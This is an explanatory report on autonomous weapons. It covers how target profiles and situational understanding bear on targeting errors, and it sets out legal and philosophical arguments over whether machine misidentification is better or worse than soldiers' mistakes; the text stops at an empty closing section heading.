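# Autonomous weapons that misread the battlefield, and how their errors compare with human error

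## What an autonomous weapon has to know before it fires

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its sensors and software determine what it strikes. Warships have carried autonomous defensive guns for more than four decades, and land mines, which also meet most definitions, are far older. Newer designs fly over land in search of targets. Some use machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from large numbers of examples, to recognise what their cameras show.

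All of these weapons act on a picture of the battlefield that can be incomplete or wrong. So do soldiers, who have fired on their own side and on families in cars in many wars. The dispute over autonomous weapons is therefore partly about how the two kinds of error compare, and it is hard to follow without understanding what the weapon is and what anyone would need to know before firing.

### Where the definition draws the line

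No definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), the most frequently cited one comes from a 2023 US Department of Defense directive, which covers any system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". ("Engage" means attack.) A weapon still counts if an operator is watching and can stop it, because it does not need the operator in order to fire.

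A United Nations expert group in Geneva agreed on similar language by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes the new text as covering systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes death. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the draft wording workable and principled and asked states not to narrow it. Lundgren and Wood find the agreed text far too broad. An interceptor that aims only at missiles is still "capable of" killing someone if the wreckage falls on a street.

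Both texts define an autonomous weapon by what it does, and neither requires artificial intelligence or a particular physical form. Both also allow for a feature central to the rest of this subject. According to A News, the weapon's operator may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where.

Two existing weapons show how much the information needed before firing can vary. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on American and allied warships, used as a last defence against missiles. Once the crew sets it to automatic, its radar searches the air around the ship, its computer checks each object's speed and course against set criteria, and the gun fires at whatever meets them. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, describes such ship defences in Știrile ProTV's *„Roboții ucigași” și dilema etică a războiului modern*, a Romanian news report.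 He says that against a very fast missile the crew only supervises and does not approve each interception, and that the danger to civilians at sea is limited.

The Harpy, an Israeli design used over land, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead inside that circles until it finds a target to dive on. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and when its receiver picks up a radar signal of the right type, it dives on the transmitter. The crew chooses the area and the type of radar, but not the particular radar it attacks. Gisel worries that radar-hunting munitions in general can hit installations that civilians also use.

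The Harpy's designers gave it a target profile, which is the set of sensed features that a weapon uses to identify a target. The Harpy's profile is a kind of radio signal, and the Phalanx's is a fast object closing on the ship. For an anti-personnel mine, the profile is a certain weight on a plate, which a child's foot can supply as well as a soldier's. A profile always stands in for the intended target. The Harpy is meant to destroy enemy radars, and the radio signal is the part of a radar that its sensor can detect.

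The Geneva group thought that a person who writes the profile does not thereby choose the target. In an automatic United Nations transcript of its September session, the chair contrasts two cases. In the first, the people planning an attack pick out a group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation. In the second, they name only a category, and the system determines which objects within it to attack. A weapon used in the second way still falls within the definition.

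A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a pilot, perhaps a thousand miles away, watches the video, picks the target and releases the missile. The AI-assisted weapons that have struck targets in Ukraine and Gaza are not autonomous either, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), although there are so far unproven claims that fully autonomous drones have killed soldiers in Ukraine.

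A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for people who then decide, and it does not fire weapons itself. Militaries have used such software since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Early versions ran on hand-built decision trees, whereas newer ones learn from data and can recognise tanks or aircraft in live sensor feeds. One of the paper's examples is MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, which combines satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors and social media posts. Palantir claims that it can alert users automatically when the data meet conditions they have set. Hepworth and colleagues describe systems that do less, showing commanders a shared picture of the situation without recommending anything.

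Some weapons are autonomous for only part of an attack. Wood and colleagues discuss drones whose software takes over for the last stretch when the link to the operator fails. The pilot may have already marked the vehicle, so that the software only follows it. Lundgren and Wood think it matters a good deal which step a military automates, and that tracking a target a person has already identified is much less fraught than finding one. Most of what follows concerns weapons that find their own targets.

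### Perceiving, comprehending, projecting

Finding a target takes more than detecting it. The standard account of what else is needed comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studied how pilots keep track of what is going on around them. In the 1990s she divided this ability, which she called situation awareness, into three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means for the task in hand, and projecting what is likely to happen next. In this report, situational understanding means all three.

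Each level builds on the one below it, so an error at a low level usually causes errors at every level above. But someone can perceive a scene perfectly and still have no idea what it means.

Suppose a car is approaching a military checkpoint at dusk. It is 150 metres away and travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, so it will reach the barrier in nine seconds. Good sensors will provide the first level in fine detail: a passenger car, its exact speed and heading, three warm shapes inside, and no sign of braking. A tired guard squinting into the headlights would probably make out less.

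The driver could be a suicide bomber, a father who hasn't seen the sign because the sun is in his eyes, or a man whose brakes are bad. The driver could also be taking a bleeding passenger to a hospital on the far side of the barrier, or fleeing someone who is shooting at the car from behind. All of these cars produce the same reading, and a sharper camera would not distinguish most of them. The facts that would help are mostly outside the camera's view, such as whether the army put the checkpoint up only that morning, whether the sign is in a language that people here read, how fast local drivers normally come down this road, and what happened around the last bend a minute ago.

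Projection is harder still, because it depends on what the driver will do and on what the people at the barrier do first. The weapon has to predict whether the car will stop if someone waves a lamp. It also has to predict whether, if a burst of fire kills the driver, the car will halt or roll into the queue of people waiting to cross.

Suppose an autonomous gun guards this checkpoint, with a target profile of "vehicle within 100 metres, moving faster than 40 kilometres an hour". It will fire on both the bomber and the father unless they brake in time. Shooting the father would not be a malfunction, because the sensors measured his car correctly and it fits the profile. The mistake comes from treating a fast, close car as an attacking one. Designers can reduce such mistakes with more data and a better profile, but the gun would still have to infer intent from what it measures. Soldiers also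 have to infer intent from what they observe. They have shot at cars like this one, and may lack the same facts the gun does.

The Phalanx has an easier task largely because very few things except missiles approach a warship low over the water at missile speed. Sensor readings are therefore nearly enough to identify a target at sea, but not on a road.

### What a lawful attack requires someone to know

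International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Somebody has to know enough about the situation to follow these rules.

An autonomous weapon has to know whether an object is a missile launcher or a lorry carrying pipes, an air-defence radar or one that guides airliners. Machines tend to do best at this kind of identification. Lundgren and Wood observe that automated methods for identifying vehicles and other equipment are generally more reliable than those for judging whether a person is a combatant.

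If the target is a person, the attacker needs to know whether that person is a fighter or a civilian, and clothing or even a rifle may not settle the question. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a posture or a raised hand may be the only sign that they are protected. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU that, judging by the technology she has seen, autonomous weapons cannot understand such "contextual signals" as a human does, and that the risk of misidentification is incredibly high. Her judgement is about present systems, and others dispute how far it holds.

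An attack on a real launcher can still be unlawful if the launcher stands beside a full shelter. Before the weapon fires, someone therefore has to have checked who is near the target as well as what the target is, and have some idea of how far the blast will reach.

Finally, all of this has to be true when the weapon fires, not just when the order went out. Gisel points to the fighter who surrenders or falls wounded between a weapon's activation and its shot, which the machine might not detect. That interval varies greatly between weapons. A crew can watch the sky while a Phalanx is live in automatic mode. A loitering munition may circle for hours after its crew last had fresh information about the area, and a mine can lie in the ground for years.

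A rifleman can check most of these facts at the time, about the person in front of him, though he may do it badly. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has to know them in advance, about a whole class of encounters that have not happened yet, or rely on the weapon's sensors to supply what is missing.

### Ways of being wrong

A weapon or a soldier can misidentify targets in two ways. A false positive is treating something that is not a lawful target as one, as when the gun fires on the father. A false negative is failing to recognise a real target, as when the gun lets the bomber drive through. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If the army lowers the speed threshold in the gun's profile, the gun will miss fewer bombers but fire on more civilians like the father.

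How often an alarm is right also depends on a third quantity, which is easy to forget. This is the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the weapon or soldier encounters. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of cars carrying attackers and 1 per cent of innocent cars. On a road where 10 cars in 10,000 carry attackers, it will flag 9 of them and about 100 innocent cars, so roughly eleven alarms in twelve will be false. On a road where half of the 10,000 cars carry attackers, the same detector will flag 4,500 of them and 50 innocent cars, so only about one alarm in ninety will be false. The same calculation applies to a human sentry who is as accurate as the detector.

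All of these are mistakes about facts. The weapon or the soldier works as intended, but from a wrong picture. A technical malfunction is something else: a fin jams, a fuse fails or a program crashes, and the weapon does what its design never intended, perhaps after identifying the target correctly. (Lundgren and Wood write "if properly functioning" into their own definition so that a broken autonomous weapon does not slip out from under rules written for working ones.)

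In a deliberate unlawful attack, the picture of the battlefield may be accurate, and the wrong lies in how people use it. WGCU mentions that a drone swarm could be programmed to kill everyone wearing a red sweater or carrying a poster. Even if the swarm struck only people who fit that profile, and so had an error rate of zero measured against it, every killing could still be a crime.

Some incidents are hard to classify. If a commander uses a target profile knowing that it will match civilians, it seems hard to call their deaths a mistake. But the argument over autonomous weapons that misread the battlefield is mainly about honest mistakes, and people who agree on everything so far disagree on two questions about them. One is whether a machine's mistake differs from a soldier's in kind or only in its causes. The other is whether a weapon would be acceptable to use if it wrongly killed fewer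 people than soldiers doing the same job in the same place.

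## The case for allowing machines that err less than soldiers

On one view, an army may use an autonomous weapon if it makes fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers would, because the choice should depend on results. Insisting on soldiers would mean accepting the extra deaths, and a family shot by mistake in their car is no better off because a person fired the gun.

Some supporters think armies would have a duty to use such weapons. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has written that if the weapons spared civilians, using them could become "a moral requirement". Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, who quote him in *Beyond the Ban*, argue that banning machines that obeyed the law better than soldiers would mean preferring more deaths to fewer merely because people did the killing. They add that the law obliges attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing a weapon, so an army that owned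 a machine less likely to harm civilians would have to use it.

All of this depends on machines doing better than soldiers, and its defenders mostly expect that in the future.

### Waiting before firing

Arkin's most distinctive reason for expecting machines to err less than soldiers is that a machine has no life to protect. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a man is reaching for a rifle has a strong motive to shoot first, because he may die if he waits. Arkin would have the machine follow what Trabucco and Heller summarise as a "first do no harm" approach, gathering as much information as it can about a doubtful target even if the enemy destroys the machine in the meantime.

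At the checkpoint described earlier, a soldier at the barrier has nine seconds to decide whether to fire on the approaching car. An unattended gun placed well ahead of the barrier could let the car drive right up to it. Nobody would die if the driver then stopped, and the army would lose only the gun if he blew himself up.

The argument is weaker when the machine is protecting somebody. If the gun stands beside people queuing to cross, letting the car come closer endangers them. Waiting also helps only if more information is coming. And the machine will wait only as long as its designers and commanders have set it to, so an army with few of these guns may well set them to fire early.

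Arkin gives five other reasons. Machines can have sensors sharper than human eyes, they feel no fear or exhaustion, and they can combine information from many sources faster. They are also free of "scenario fulfilment", the habit of disregarding whatever does not fit the story one expected, although designers can build their own expectations into a target profile, as they did with the checkpoint gun. Finally, a machine working alongside soldiers could report their violations, though this reason concerns crimes more than mistakes.

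### Heller's argument

Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, makes the most detailed case in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that a machine only has to do better than the tired and frightened people whom armies actually send. Critics object that a machine cannot understand people as a soldier can, but Heller thinks they are imagining a soldier who sees accurately, reasons clearly, keeps fear and anger out of his judgement, and reliably does what he has decided to do. He cites decades of psychological research on how people decide under stress to argue that no army has such soldiers.

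Heller also argues that the law seldom requires an attacker to assess people's intentions to tell fighters from civilians, contrary to the view of the campaign group Human Rights Watch. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target at any time, even asleep, whatever his intentions. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and the Red Cross's guidance ties this to specific acts, such as firing at troops, marking targets or delivering ammunition to the front line. The act must be designed to support one side, but the guidance treats that as an objective feature of the act. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise argues that critics misunderstand what the law on distinguishing civilians requires, and that they define autonomous weapons too broadly.

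The third step is that machines can learn to spot a uniform, a rifle or a raised hand, because this is object recognition. Soldiers often cannot use their ability to read people anyway because, as Schmitt and Thurnher point out in *Out of the Loop*, human crews routinely attack targets beyond visual range. Sensors and software keep improving, while the limits of human judgement persist. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have.

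The third step needs the most support. In one of Trabucco and Heller's examples, a civilian lorry loaded with building supplies is parked where enemy forces operate. To spare it, an attacker must recognise it as a vehicle, then as a lorry, then as civilian, and finally as carrying building supplies and not ammunition. The first two are ordinary object recognition, but the last depends on cargo hidden under a tarpaulin. A soldier faces the same difficulty, as Heller would reply, but a fact can be objective without being visible to a sensor. Delivering ammunition to the front and delivering water are both outward acts, and they may look alike from the air.

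### Recognising a surrender

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, quoted by Heller, makes a similar point about surrender. The actions that signal surrender vary between countries and types of military unit, and the two sides may have different conventions. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender is "fundamentally a question of recognizing an intention".

Heller bases the answer on Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, which protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". According to the Red Cross's commentary, a soldier on land usually does this by laying down his arms and raising his hands, or by ceasing fire and coming out of shelter with a white flag. An aircrew waggles the plane's wings, and a ship's crew stops firing and lowers the flag. A soldier who wants to give up but shows no sign of it remains a lawful target, but one with his hands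 up is protected even if the other side suspects a trick.

Sparrow also argues that because some surrenders are tricks, the machine would have to tell real intentions from feigned ones. Heller agrees that this is harder, but doubts that people are good at it. Michael Schmitt, an expert on the law of war, notes that weaker forces have posed as civilians or other protected people for centuries, and Heller adds that they would have abandoned the tactic long ago if it never worked. The best clue to a false surrender is an action, such as reaching for the rifle the person has just put down. A machine can watch for that too, and if Arkin is right, it can risk watching for longer.

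Heller seems to be right on the legal point, since the rule protects those who show that they are surrendering, whatever they privately intend. But surrender can still be hard to recognise. The treaty also covers anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight, and Sparrow's objection concerns those circumstances. A soldier pinned down with a broken arm may have to improvise a signal, and an unconscious soldier can't give one. Heller makes a good case that machines could learn to recognise the standard gestures, but this leaves open how often soldiers manage to make them.

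### Where Heller thinks people do better

Heller accepts that machines will not match people at everything. He has no doubt that a soldier could recognise better than a machine that children with realistic toy guns are playing, when nothing their mother shouts makes this clear. He also accepts that machines will never read minds as people do. But he argues that soldiers may not use their abilities well, and that a recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, for example, may shoot anyway.

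Heller concedes more on proportionality, which requires weighing civilian harm against military gain. Software can estimate whom a blast will reach, but it is much harder to programme a weapon to judge how many civilians may lose their water supply for the sake of destroying a tank. Schmitt thought machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage in the near future. Heller agrees that they will struggle in some settings, but sees no reason to believe that soldiers do better.

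One way around these limits is to restrict where the weapons operate. Missile defence and attacks on submarines at sea raise few questions about civilians. Trabucco and Heller also suggest letting a weapon attack only categories of target that are unquestionably lawful, which would make it less useful but safer. Even Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged, though he still thinks such targeting is wrong.

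Heller also concedes that the most persuasive objection is that governments can more easily start wars that have fewer casualties. A weapon that makes fewer mistakes in each attack could therefore still lead to more deaths overall by making wars more frequent. Heller replies that most weapons of the past century have had this effect. That may be so, but anyone who judges weapons by their results has to count those deaths as well.

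### Two figures of about 95 per cent

Heller supports his claim about recognition with two figures. By his account, a system built by the Chinese company Malong Technologies sorts photographs of consumer objects, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people do. PatScan, a security product from Patriot One, recognises some kinds of weapon, such as semi-automatic assault rifles, with nearly 95 per cent certainty. He takes both figures from Winter's *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (2020), which cites a Malong press release and, for PatScan, largely the vendor's web pages.

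Malong placed first in WebVision's 2017 image-recognition contest with a score of 0.9478, according to the contest's *Challenge Results*. But *CurriculumNet* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2018), Malong's own paper on the system, explains that the contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among five guesses. The other four guesses would not help a weapon that fires on its first. The winning entry combined six networks, and the best single network in the paper got its first guess wrong about 21 per cent of the time.

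The pictures came from Flickr and Google image searches, and the categories included bananas, taxis and dogs. Malong Technologies put human accuracy at 94 to 94.9 per cent "on the same task". But Guo and colleagues compare their score with human performance on ImageNet, an older collection with the same thousand categories but different photographs, so the people and the machine may have been tested on different pictures.

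Another experiment in the paper is more relevant to war. Guo and colleagues trained a network on the contest's photographs and then tested it on ImageNet's. Its first guess was wrong 27.9 per cent of the time on the contest's photographs and 35.2 per cent on ImageNet's. A network trained on ImageNet also did about six points worse on the contest's photographs than on ImageNet's, so the gap was not simply due to ImageNet being harder. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it is used in. Here, switching between two sets of ordinary internet photographs was enough to cause it, without smoke, wreckage or camouflage. Newer networks would no doubt score higher on both sets, but those scores would not measure how often the networks mistake a farmer's tool for a rifle at 300 metres.

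The PatScan figure is harder to interpret because Heller calls it "certainty", while Trabucco and Heller call it "accuracy". A poorly calibrated program can report 95 per cent certainty and be right much less often. Trabucco and Heller also say the product checks people who pass through a doorway or turnstile, a far more orderly scene than a street battle.

The figure also doesn't show how often PatScan raises an alarm over something harmless. According to Best Practice AI, the company claims that a radar-based version detects 91.6 per cent of weapons and correctly clears 94.4 per cent of people without one. If 10 visitors in 10,000 were armed, it would catch about 9 of them and flag roughly 560 innocent people. A weapon that fired on every alarm would kill those people, whereas a guard would only inconvenience them by searching their bags.

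Vendors' claims about such products also need independent checks. According to Army Times' *VA hospitals pay for AI weapons scanners testers say are error prone* (2025), another scanner maker, Evolv, had advertised that its machine "drastically reduces human errors by security guards". The US Federal Trade Commission sued in 2024, calling that claim and others false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Nearly a year later, the company had released no independent tests to support them. PatScan may be better, but its maker's own figure is weak evidence of that.

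Winter thinks machines may now observe and recognise things better than people, but that they lag well behind in judgement. He concludes that using autonomous weapons based on 2020 technology would be unlawful. Heller can accept this because his claim is about the future. Heller's two figures make it plausible that machines can match people at naming clearly visible objects in good conditions, but they do not measure how either would perform in combat. Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that a systematic comparison of soldiers and machines is "completely absent" from the debate.

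### Certifying the weapon beforehand

Many critics would allow autonomous weapons only under "meaningful human control". One influential definition, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, requires a person who is fully aware of the situation in the target area, has enough time to deliberate, and can quickly call off the attack. Heller objects that this person would have most of a soldier's failings, along with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. He also expects fast weapons and large swarms to leave people too little time to control them.

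Heller prefers "meaningful human certification", a proposal by M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). It moves human judgement to before the attack. First, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is lawful under specified conditions. Then the military and the manufacturer must show through rigorous testing that the weapon can identify and attack such a target better than people would in similar circumstances. After that, nobody has to approve each shot. Heller likes the timing because people who programme and activate a weapon can usually take their time, away from the noise and danger of battle.

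Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already passes the test when its target is a well-mapped building. But one of her cases shows that careful planning can also fail. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers missed the error. Teams usually plan such missions days or weeks ahead, so the mistake was not a decision made in seconds.

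The second stage is the obstacle for weapons that attack moving or unexpected targets. Heller would approve a weapon that did at least as well as soldiers, but Cummings wants it to do significantly better. In 2019 she wrote that vision systems based on machine learning did not meet her standard and would not in the near future, and that engineers did not know how to test them for possible errors. She would put the burden of proof on manufacturers and the armed forces that buy from them, and end American arms makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. If a weapon did pass, she thinks armies would be obliged to use it.

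Either threshold requires a human baseline, the measured error rate of people doing the same task in the same conditions. Trabucco and Heller propose research that would help supply one. Researchers would list what an attacker must recognise and judge in each kind of attack, then assess both soldiers and machines on those tasks. Without such measurements, a certifier would have to compare the weapon with an imagined soldier, as Heller accuses the critics of doing.

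## The case that machine errors are worse in kind

Even if researchers made the comparison that Trabucco and Heller call for and found that machines wrongly killed fewer people than soldiers did, many opponents of autonomous weapons would still object. They make three claims that are easily confused. The first is that machines match patterns without understanding what people are doing. The second is that a faulty model repeats its mistake faster and more widely than any soldier could. The third is that killing by machine wrongs the victim even when the weapon has identified its target correctly. Whether better accuracy could answer the objection depends on which claim someone is making.

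### Matching patterns and understanding people

The roboticist Noel Sharkey argues in *Killing Made Easy* (2012) that a robot's cameras, lasers and heat sensors may show that something is a human being, but not much else. A programmer could write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the robot would need a precise definition of a civilian, which the law does not supply. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and Additional Protocol I says in essence that a civilian is anyone who is not a combatant.

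Sharkey thinks better sensors and a better definition would still not be enough against fighters without uniforms. A soldier in such a war has to work out what people intend and what they are likely to do next, which Endsley calls comprehension and projection. "Humans understand one another in a way that machines cannot," Sharkey writes. He gives the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. In either scene, a sensor could detect every rifle but miss the reasons to hold fire. He concedes that if all the enemy's fighters wore clearly marked uniforms, the problems might be much the same as in ordinary bombardment.

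The point about definitions is weaker now, because software that learns from examples does not need anyone to write down what a civilian is. But somebody still has to label the examples, and a photograph of armed men digging beside a road may show them burying a friend or laying a bomb.

Wood and Rebera (2026) give a more recent version of the argument in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They argue that people respond to situations in ways that nobody can turn into rules. Suppose a weapon finds an enemy soldier bathing or enjoying the sunshine. It may correctly identify him as a lawful target but miss everything about the scene that would make a person hesitate. They reason that if engineers could codify this sensitivity, they probably would have done so already. That inference seems hasty, because networks learn to recognise faces from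 examples even though nobody can write down rules for doing it.

Whether a man was laying a bomb is a question of fact, and a machine that understood nothing could in principle answer it correctly more often than a soldier who understood a good deal. For questions like this, the claim about understanding is a prediction that machines will make more mistakes, and evidence could prove it wrong. Sharkey seems to accept this. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he suspects that telling fighters from civilians as well as people do may be beyond computation, but adds in a footnote that, as a scientist, he cannot rule out some unexpected event changing his mind.

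Critics can still argue that a good average proves less about a machine than about a soldier. Because of distribution shift, a weapon might score well on thousands of test scenes and then fire on the first funeral it encounters. Sharkey warns that machines can go wrong "in a way that no human ever would". If so, testers who consider only human mistakes may leave out the scenes that would expose the machine's errors. This is a good reason to distrust a low error rate unless it holds up in the conditions where the weapon will be used.

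Proportionality is harder to settle by testing. Peter Asaro, who writes about the ethics of military robots, argues in a passage quoted by Heller that when people weigh a military objective against the lives at risk, they partly set the value of each. If he is right, there may be no correct answer against which to score either a machine or a commander. Testers could check whether a weapon's choices fell within the range that reasonable commanders would accept, but this would measure the weapon's agreement with people rather than its accuracy.

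### The mother and the toy guns

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives an example that both sides often cite, adapted from the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier could recognise that she is afraid and the children are playing, and hold fire. An autonomous weapon "might see only a person running toward it and two armed individuals", and attack.

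Human Rights Watch attributes the difference to emotion. Soldiers can work out what others feel and intend partly because they have feelings themselves, and the group thinks no technical fix could give a machine this ability.

In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), the international lawyer Marco Sassòli replies that the family's intentions do not matter. The soldier could not lawfully shoot the children if their guns were plainly toys, even if their mother were urging them to hate and they truly wanted to kill him. Heller agrees. Children can lose their protection by taking a direct part in the fighting, but pointing a toy at a soldier does not count. The soldier or the machine therefore has to tell a toy from a rifle, which is a matter of recognising objects.

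Heller then considers a version of the case that is harder for his own side, in which the toys are such good copies of an AK-47 that neither a person nor a machine could tell them from real ones. The mother's words are now the best evidence. If she shouts "put your toys down", the weapon only has to recognise the words, and it may be able to do so even in a language the soldier doesn't understand.

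Heller concedes the version of the case in which she shouts nothing so helpful. A machine might correctly classify her expression as fear rather than anger, but the soldier would have a better idea of what she is afraid of, which is probably that he is about to make a terrible mistake. He would also be better at seeing that the children are playing.

This surviving version is narrower than the original, but it does not seem far-fetched. A terrified parent may just scream her children's names. But the case depends on distance. A drone pilot watching from several thousand metres could not hear the mother or read her face, so would lose most of the advantage a soldier on the ground has over a machine.

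The soldier's better understanding might not save the children. He might see two rifles and shoot before he had made sense of the rest. An unattended gun that waited, as Arkin proposes, would spare the family without understanding the game. Researchers could stage scenes like this with actors and compare how often soldiers and machines fired. Sassòli himself calls for agreed parameters for comparing the two.

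Human Rights Watch gives another example that no such test would resolve. A child points a gun at a robot, and the robot shoots the child. The shooting might be lawful, and the robot might have read the situation correctly. A soldier might think of his own children and try to capture the child or go another way, so the objection is to the robot's lack of mercy. An army could make its robots act more mercifully by forbidding them to fire on children, but the mercy would be that of the people who wrote the rule. Heller answers that the law does not require compassion, and that stress and anger do far more harm in combat than compassion does good.

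### One mistake made many times

James Dawes, who studies human rights and military AI, argues in Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* that machine errors can spread on a much larger scale than human ones. He does not claim that soldiers avoid the mistakes machines make, but he likens the difference between human and algorithmic error to the difference between mailing a letter and tweeting. If an army ran one targeting algorithm across a whole continent, its misidentifications could do far more harm than a mistaken American drone strike in Afghanistan.

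Suppose that drivers in the region speed up at dusk to get home before a curfew. A guard who does not know this endangers the drivers at his own barrier. If the army has put the checkpoint gun at 200 barriers, all with the same target profile, it endangers drivers at all of them on the same evening. Such errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together because the decision-makers share software, data or assumptions. Guards share assumptions too, but one may hesitate where another fires.

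Dawes compares autonomous weapons to a runaway gun, an example taken from the weapons expert Paul Scharre. Such a gun keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger, but its crew can break the ammunition belt or point the barrel somewhere safe. Dawes says that autonomous weapons by definition lack such a safeguard. This is too strong, because the usual definitions include weapons that an operator can watch and stop. It is true, however, of a weapon that has flown out of contact with its operator, or one that fires faster than its supervisor can react.

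A weapon can spread errors even when it works as designed. Dawes gives three civilian examples of software that did this. A neural network for Pittsburgh hospitals treated asthma as lowering the risk from pneumonia, Google's image recognition labelled Black people as gorillas, and an Amazon recruitment tool marked women down. These cases show how a single wrong lesson can affect everyone a system assesses, though they don't show how often a weapon would fail.

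Dawes adds that the makers of such systems often do not know why the systems fail. Wood and Rebera describe a hypothetical case in war in which object-recognition software flags an unarmed man as a threat because of something unidentified in its training. A person who has to decide whether to attack looks at the footage, sees no weapon, and leaves the man alone. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon, the weapon may attack. The commander also cannot easily restrict the weapon to places where it will avoid this mistake, because nobody knows in advance what causes it.

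Better accuracy would answer part of this objection, because an average error rate already counts every repeated death. The 200 guns could repeat their mistakes and still kill fewer innocent drivers over several years than 200 groups of guards would. But an average does not show how the deaths were spread over time. Guards' mistakes may come one at a time, so that commanders can notice a pattern and change the orders, whereas the guns might kill most of their victims in one evening. A trial that did not include such an evening would make the guns look far safer than they are.

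An army can also limit the damage without improving the software, by using fewer weapons, confining them to small areas and short periods, and keeping a way to switch them off. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), autonomous weapons in use today attack missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC warns that armies are loosening these constraints just as swarms and AI-based targeting arrive. Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers who find a fault may be able to correct every gun at once, while an army has to retrain its guards. The balance between these risks and benefits depends on the particular weapon and how an army uses it.

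### Killing by machine as a wrong in itself

The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, quoted by Heller, says that one could oppose even a perfect killer robot that fully obeyed the law of war. On this view, the victim has a complaint even if the weapon made no mistake. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, thought that letting a machine decide whether to use force may treat a person as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". He wanted a human to make that decision afresh each time.

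The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a related position. "Decisions to kill and destroy are a human responsibility," it said in a statement reported in Popular Science's *The International Community Is About To Debate Killer Robots*. Its 2018 report, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, held that human control was necessary for ethical as well as legal reasons. In a passage Heller quotes, the report suggests that users who do not know exactly what the weapon will attack are not applying their intent to each specific attack.

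Heller's main reply is that the weapon decides nothing. It follows a rule such as "fire if the camera image matches the database with more than 95 per cent probability, and otherwise keep searching". People chose that target profile and a person switched the weapon on, so people decided to kill. Wood and Rebera, who stress what machines lack, agree that machines only execute processes. Even Sparrow, who holds that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves, grants that a robot could be seen as a tool one person uses to try to kill another whose identity is not yet settled.

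Heller also argues that much human killing is just as remote. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet never sees the people below. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can be dropped from a helicopter after a sonar contact and attacks any submarine within range. Artillery crews fire barrages to cover an area, not to hit particular people. In what the United States calls signature strikes, drone crews have killed groups of men whose names they did not know, because the men showed characteristics associated with terrorism. If none of this robs the victims of their dignity, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon would. Heller thinks the dignity objection is really an objection to modern warfare.

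The reply works well against the idea that nobody has decided to kill, but less well against Heyns, who wanted someone to consider the particular person about to die. Someone who chooses a category of target has not done that. Critics can also say that signature strikes were wrong for the same reason, but then they have to condemn torpedoes and artillery barrages too, which militaries have used for decades without much ethical objection, or explain what makes those different. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) proposes prohibiting only some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. The dignity argument barely applies to a Phalanx shooting down a missile, since nobody is aboard.

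The argument does not depend on how often the weapon is wrong, so greater accuracy could not refute it. In 2009, Sharkey, Asaro, Sparrow and Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which began calling for limits on armed robots. According to ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, its members declared that a human being must be responsible for decisions to use violent force, without claiming that law, philosophy or science could prove it. Heller admits that he cannot rebut views of this kind.

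People who accept that killing by machine is wrong in itself could still think that greater accuracy outweighs that wrong. Sparrow acknowledges that there would be a strong case for a weapon that killed fewer civilians than human troops do. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object that machines cannot act for the right reasons, but suggest that cutting civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override their objection. Daniele Amoroso and his co-authors disagree, and say that no foreseeable improvement in the technology could override human dignity. Taken literally, this means that machines should not do the killing, however many more civilians soldiers would kill instead.

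## The case for judging people and machines together

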